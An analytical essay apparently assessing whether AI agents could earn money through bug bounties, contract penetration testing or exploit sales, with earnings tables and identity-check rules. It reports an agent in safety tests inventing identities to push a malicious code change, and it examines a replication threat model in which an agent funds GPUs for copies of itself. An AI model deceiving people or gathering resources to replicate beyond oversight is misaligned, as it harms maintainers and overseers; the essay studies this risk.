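An unsupervised agent can't lawfully collect a bounty through HackerOne. The terms define a member as an individual or an entity, and anyone who registers declares that they are self-employed or represent a business. An agent with no operator is neither an individual nor an entity, and it can't truthfully provide an identity document or sign a tax form. The terms also forbid asking someone else to open an account for one's own use or benefit.

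The rules also exclude unsupervised agents from unpaid work. A person who declines the identity check can still report to a VDP on either platform, but HackerOne requires a human to confirm a hackbot's findings there, and Bugcrowd requires evidence of a person at every submission. An agent acting alone therefore has no permitted way to build a reputation on either platform.

These rules cover only part of the market, since HackerOne's clients probably account for a little under half of all bounty payments. Companies that pay researchers directly set their own terms. Tax and sanctions laws still apply to these companies, so many probably need similar details before they pay, though they may ask for them later in the process.

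HackerOne's terms don't limit how a member spends a reward, so they don't prevent a loosely supervised agent's winnings from paying for more computing power.

Besides helping with tax and spam, knowing who is behind a submission gives the recipient someone to hold responsible. *Policy Pulse* reports that agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer open-source maintainer to approve a malicious change. The attempts failed, and the institute contained the problem in about an hour. No bounty was at stake, but the incident helps explain why people who receive reports from strangers want this accountability.

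### Honest researchers whom the rules exclude

Identity checks also keep out people who have done nothing wrong. If Veriff doesn't support a researcher's identity document, HackerOne won't review it by hand or make an exception, so the researcher's chance of earning money depends on which government issued it. Sanctions can exclude everyone living in a region.

Some researchers have acceptable identity documents but don't want to hand them over. Gioino (2026) reported in February that researchers had found nearly 2,500 files from Persona, an identity-checking company used by the messaging service Discord, openly accessible online. The files showed that Persona compared faces with watchlists and screened people against lists of politically exposed persons. HackerOne and Bugcrowd use other companies, so the incident isn't evidence of a fault in their checks, but it shows that an identity check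 can involve more than comparing a face with a passport.

Researchers may also prefer to report flaws anonymously because they fear legal trouble. In June 2026, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analyzed a breach at Latvijas Valsts meži, the state forestry company, according to *Policy Pulse*. GitHub acknowledges that identifying information can put a researcher at risk and says it shares such information with third parties only with the researcher's written permission.

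Civil liberties groups have raised a related objection to a New York bill that would require web crawlers, programs that automatically read websites, to identify their operators when they visit news sites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and 18 other organizations asked the governor to veto it, arguing that it targets anonymity and would expose researchers and journalists to liability for using automated tools to read the open web. The comparison with bounties is imperfect because a crawler would identify its operator to every site it visited, while a bounty hunter shows a document to a platform and its contractor and can keep a public pseudonym.

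Pseudonyms and open VDPs address much of the criticism about publicity and the freedom to report a flaw, but they don't help an honest researcher who needs the income. A company that offers only a paid program may also lose out, because a researcher who can't use it may not look for another way to reach the company.

There seems to be no public count of researchers who have failed or declined the checks, so it is hard to compare this loss with the spam that the checks prevent. The checks probably do the most harm to individuals in countries whose documents the checking companies don't support. Most firms that run agents can easily name a representative with an accepted passport. A rule that HackerOne adopted partly in response to AI may therefore deprive some human hunters of income while barely inconveniencing the companies that run agents.

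## How much a capable agent could earn in a year

An operator who passes these checks keeps the agent's winnings minus the cost of running it. No operator has published a full year's accounts, so this estimate starts from what human hunters earn and subtracts what one firm's agent cost. In Case A, the agent earns as much as the average researcher Google pays. In Case B, it earns the average for HackerOne's top 100 earners. In Case C, one operator runs many copies that together win 10% or 50% of what HackerOne's clients pay out.

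| Input | Value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, yearly rewards | $22,900 | Google's $17.1 million ÷ 747 researchers |
| Case B, yearly rewards | $318,000 | $31.8 million ÷ 100 hunters |
| Case C, yearly pool | $89.1 million | HackerOne's payouts to June 2026, for 92,194 valid reports |
| Running cost of one agent | $60,000 | FireCompass's $5,000 a month × 12 |
| Accepted reports for that money | 76 | FireCompass's 19 in one quarter × 4 |
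| Share of real flaws that are duplicates | 32.4% | 208 of XBOW's 641 |

### One agent

Case A loses $37,100 a year ($22,900 − $60,000), and the agent would break even only if it cost about $1,900 a month. Case B earns $258,000 a year ($318,000 − $60,000).

Case A is probably too high for an average hunter, since Google's figure leaves out everyone who searched and won nothing. Salesforce reports that its program paid over $6.2 million in 2025 and had 696 participating hackers, an average of about $8,900 each.

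The few agents with known results fall between the two cases or below Case A. FireCompass's 76 accepted reports a year would bring in about $73,000 at HackerOne's average reward. Thacker and JD listed $53,326 for half a year, or about $107,000 a year, which is nearly five times Case A and a third of Case B. XBOW reportedly earned less than $40,000 over about two years, which is below Case A's annual rate.

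FireCompass described its $5,000 a month as a budget for cloud and AI computing in a blog post, but said in a press release that it also covered human oversight. If it did cover oversight, the firm's agent made a small profit at average rewards. If not, a full-time reviewer at $50 an hour would add about $104,000 a year in costs and cut Case B's net income to about $154,000.

### Case B with lower rewards and more duplicates

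Suppose that programs halve their rewards and the share of the agent's real findings that are duplicates doubles. Starting from XBOW's rate, duplicates would rise from 32.4% to 64.9% of real flaws, and the share the agent reports first would fall from 67.6% to 35.1%. The extra duplicates alone would reduce the agent's total rewards to 35.1 ÷ 67.6 = 0.52 of what they were.

| Case B | Rewards | Running cost | Net income |
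|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | $318,000 | $60,000 | $258,000 |
| Rewards halved | $159,000 | $60,000 | $99,000 |
| Duplicates doubled | $165,400 | $60,000 | $105,400 |
| Both | $82,700 | $60,000 | $22,700 |

Together, the two changes cut rewards by 74% and net income by 91%. Net income falls more because the agent costs as much to run as before. Paying even one part-time reviewer would then bring an operator close to a loss.

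The assumption that rewards halve is mild for some programs. The Internet Bug Bounty cut its rewards by 76% for critical flaws, 77% for high, 84% for medium and 89% for low, according to CNews, citing The Register. A medium flaw now earns $297, down from $1,843. But the average payment per valid report across HackerOne held steady up to June 2026, so a general halving remains a guess.

How much a higher duplicate rate reduces rewards depends on the operator's current rate. A hunter whose rate doubled from 10% to 20% would lose 11% of their rewards. FireCompass's rate could not double, because about three-quarters of its real findings were already duplicates.

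### Many copies

An agent that won 10% of HackerOne's bounty pool would earn $8.91 million a year, which would take about 9,200 valid reports at an average of $966 each. Winning 50% would bring in $44.55 million and take about 46,100 reports.

Running costs are harder to estimate at that size, so the table uses two rates. The high rate is FireCompass's $60,000 for every 76 accepted reports. The low rate is the $105 in model fees per flaw from the Windows test, which involved no competition with rivals.

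| Case C (millions of dollars) | Rewards | Cost, high rate | Net, high rate | Cost, low rate | Net, low rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the pool | 8.91 | 7.28 | +1.63 | 0.97 | +7.94 |
| 10%, rewards halved and duplicates doubled | 2.32 | 7.28 | −4.96 | 0.97 | +1.35 |
| 50% of the pool | 44.55 | 36.39 | +8.16 | 4.84 | +39.71 |
| 50%, rewards halved and duplicates doubled | 11.58 | 36.39 | −24.81 | 4.84 | +6.74 |

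The operator would stop searching long before losing $24.81 million, so the negative figures mean that the business would not exist at that scale.

Neither rate includes enough human checking. HackerOne says programs confirm about 25% of findings as exploitable. If the same share of an operator's reports were valid, 9,200 valid reports would require about 36,900 submissions, or 101 a day. HackerOne wants a human expert to confirm each one. At an hour per report and $50 an hour, that would cost about $1.84 million, more than the $1.63 million margin at the high rate.

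Case C is also far from anything that has happened. HackerOne (2025) counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, about 0.7% of the 84,900 valid reports in that year's figures. An operator with 10% of the pool would need roughly fifteen times the share that all agents combined had then, though agents have improved a lot since. An operator with 50% would earn more than HackerOne's top hundred earners combined, who took 39%. Clients would surely cut rewards or run the same agent themselves before then.

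### Why a second copy earns less than the first

The estimate for Case C assumes that each copy finds different flaws, but copies of one model tend to find the same ones, as Sprague argued.

The best measurement of how much a second run adds comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They ran 24 combinations of model and software twice each on a real open-source codebase whose flaws were not yet public. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws found by two runs of the same model combined. A second run therefore increases the number of flaws found by between 10% (1 ÷ 0.91 − 1) and 47% (1 ÷ 0.68 − 1).

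If rewards rise in proportion to the number of flaws found, a second copy in Case B would bring in between $32,000 and $149,000 more on the same targets and cost another $60,000 to run, so it could make or lose money. In Case A, the second copy would add between $2,300 and $10,800, so the operator would lose more money. These figures are rough because the measurement comes from a single codebase and counts flaws rather than dollars.

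Copies of an agent also seem to miss the same things. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark for business logic flaws, reports reruns of 20 selected attempts under the same conditions. The ten attempts that had originally failed all failed again, and so did five of the ten that had originally succeeded. The sample was small and hand-picked, though, and more reruns might have worked.

Using different models helps more than rerunning the same one. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best single combination found only 60% of them over its two runs, and about 14% were found by exactly one model. Strong cheap models also found about as much as the leading ones at roughly a tenth of the cost. An operator with a fixed budget would therefore do better to rent several cheap models than to rerun one expensive model.

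The gains from mixing models shrink too. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a known flaw. The best model explained 207 of the flaws correctly. The other seven together added 35, a gain of 17%, and none found the remaining 23. Almost every model found the easy flaws, which in a bounty program would mean many reports of the same flaw and one payment. The test is easier than bounty hunting because the models knew which change to examine.

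Operators can try to make their copies search differently, but simple instructions may not be enough. *TIDE* (2026) is about finding problems in documents and code rather than security flaws. Its parallel agents shared no information and converged on the same few problems. Telling the later agents to look for less obvious ones raised coverage in one setting, but the group still did worse there than a single agent. Telling an agent what others had already found worked better.

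An operator can share that list among its own copies of the agent, but not with rivals, who may be running the same model. Linux's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, describes bugs found with AI as surfacing "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

Copies of an agent compete less when they search different targets. Ten copies on ten equally good programs can earn close to ten times as much as one. But a hundred programs pay most of HackerOne's bounties, so a fleet would soon have to crowd into those or spread to worse ones.

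### The input that matters most

A single agent's yearly income depends mostly on how good it is compared with its competitors. Moving from Case A to Case B adds about $295,000. Halving Case B's rewards lowers its income by $159,000, doubling its duplicates lowers it by about $153,000, and doubling its running cost lowers it by $60,000.

An agent's success depends on finding valuable flaws before anyone else reports them. If it becomes twice as capable but its rivals' agents do too, it may earn no more than before. Human hunters are also changing what they look for. Sprague told Zorz that 68% of the researchers HackerOne surveyed in 2026 said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties.

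For the next year, $20,000 to $110,000 in rewards seems the most defensible range for one well-run agent with a competent operator. After $60,000 in costs, the result would range from a $40,000 loss to a $50,000 profit. Case B is possible for an agent clearly ahead of the others, but no operator has shown earnings like that over a year.

### What the money would buy

The median information security analyst in the United States earned about $125,000 in 2024. Case B's net income is about twice that, but it falls to less than a fifth of the analyst's salary if rewards halve and duplicates double. The analyst also gets paid in months when they find nothing. Thacker and JD's $107,000 a year would be less than one such salary, even before subtracting costs and splitting it between two people.

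Computing power is the more relevant comparison for an agent that might want to run more copies of itself. If a high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs large language models, rents for $3 an hour, running one all year costs $3 × 8,760 hours = $26,280. Prices vary, and at $6 an hour every count below would halve.

| Case | Net income | GPUs it would rent for a year |
|---|---|---|
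| A | −$37,100 | None |
| B | $258,000 | 10 |
| B, rewards halved and duplicates doubled | $22,700 | 1 |
| C, 10% of the pool, high cost | $1.63 million | 62 |
| C, 10% of the pool, low cost | $7.94 million | 302 |
| C, 50% of the pool, high cost | $8.16 million | 310 |
| C, 50% of the pool, low cost | $39.71 million | 1,511 |

Large open-weight models often need eight or more such GPUs, and eight cost about $210,000 a year. An agent that earned as much as Case B could pay for its own server instead of the $60,000 of rented computing and have about $108,000 left over. Even the largest sum in the table would pay for only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that the biggest AI companies run.

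### Companies that pay for testing under contract

An agent could also sell this skill through penetration tests, which companies hire firms to carry out for an agreed fee. FireCompass puts the usual price of a manual test at $2,400 to $10,000 for one application, and at $40,000 or more for complex jobs. The company sells a cheaper alternative, so it has some reason to make manual testing look expensive.

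At those prices, six to twenty-five jobs would cover $60,000 in running costs. An operator who got one $10,000 job a month would take in $120,000 a year, more than Thacker and JD's annual rate. This work also avoids two of the largest risks in bounty hunting, because the client pays even if the tester finds little, and another tester's earlier report doesn't reduce the fee.

In return, the client wants a contract with a legal entity it can hold responsible, and it expects the results to stay confidential. It gives that entity permission to test its systems and often accounts on them. The operator must also pay to find clients and is responsible for any damage the agent does. The steadier income helps explain why XBOW and FireCompass use bounties mainly as advertising. Prices may fall, though. FireCompass itself argues that agents make testing much cheaper, and competition would pass that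 saving on to clients.

### The market for undisclosed flaws

Some buyers want to use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and will pay for them. Most are governments, or brokers and contractors who supply governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense published offers of $5 million to $7 million for a chain of flaws that takes over an iPhone without its owner doing anything. Apple's own top reward is $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses.

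Like the largest bounties, these are advertised prices. The buyer wants an attack that works reliably on current devices, which is much harder to produce than the crashes in the Windows test. Buyers commonly demand exclusive rights and secrecy, which keeps the software's users exposed, and they may pay in installments that stop if the maker repairs the flaw.

The law also limits who can sell to whom. The US, the EU countries and other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, control exports of certain hacking tools. Sanctions rule out some buyers entirely, and a seller who knows the buyer plans a crime can also be liable. A lawful broker therefore has to know who the seller is, and the seller has to know a good deal about the broker.

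Selling vulnerabilities pays the most per sale, but very few sellers ever get the top prices. Contract testing pays less per job but far more predictably. Bounties are the easiest to start with because a new hunter needs no client. All three normally require an identifiable seller.

### An agent with nobody behind it

An unsupervised agent could find the same flaws as an operator's agent, so its potential gross income is the same, from about $23,000 a year in Case A to $318,000 in Case B. Under the identity rules, it could lawfully collect none of that through HackerOne, and probably little from contract clients or companies that pay researchers directly.

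The agent would also need money before it earned any, because computing is billed monthly and rewards can take far longer. HackerOne reports an average of 62 days to fix a flaw, and some programs pay only after the fix. According to CNews, the researcher Jakub Ciolek expected about $8,500 from the Internet Bug Bounty for two flaws he reported in autumn 2025. He was still waiting months later, after the software's developers had fixed both. With a computing bill of $5,000 a month, an agent that waited three months would need $15,000 in reserve.

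Bounties are a poor fit for the copying part of METR's threat model. If the whole bounty market pays about $200 million a year and each copy costs $60,000 a year to run, the market could support at most about 3,300 copies, even if they won every bounty. HackerOne's pool alone would support fewer than 1,500. A tenfold fall in running costs would raise the limit tenfold, but it would also help every competing hunter, and copies that find the same flaws would run out of income well before reaching the limit.

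In the remaining case, the agent is loosely supervised, and its operator could collect Case B's $258,000 and spend all of it on computing for the agent. At these prices, that would pay for about ten GPUs, enough to keep one agent running and perhaps to start a few more. The agent would still depend on the operator, who could stop paying at any time.
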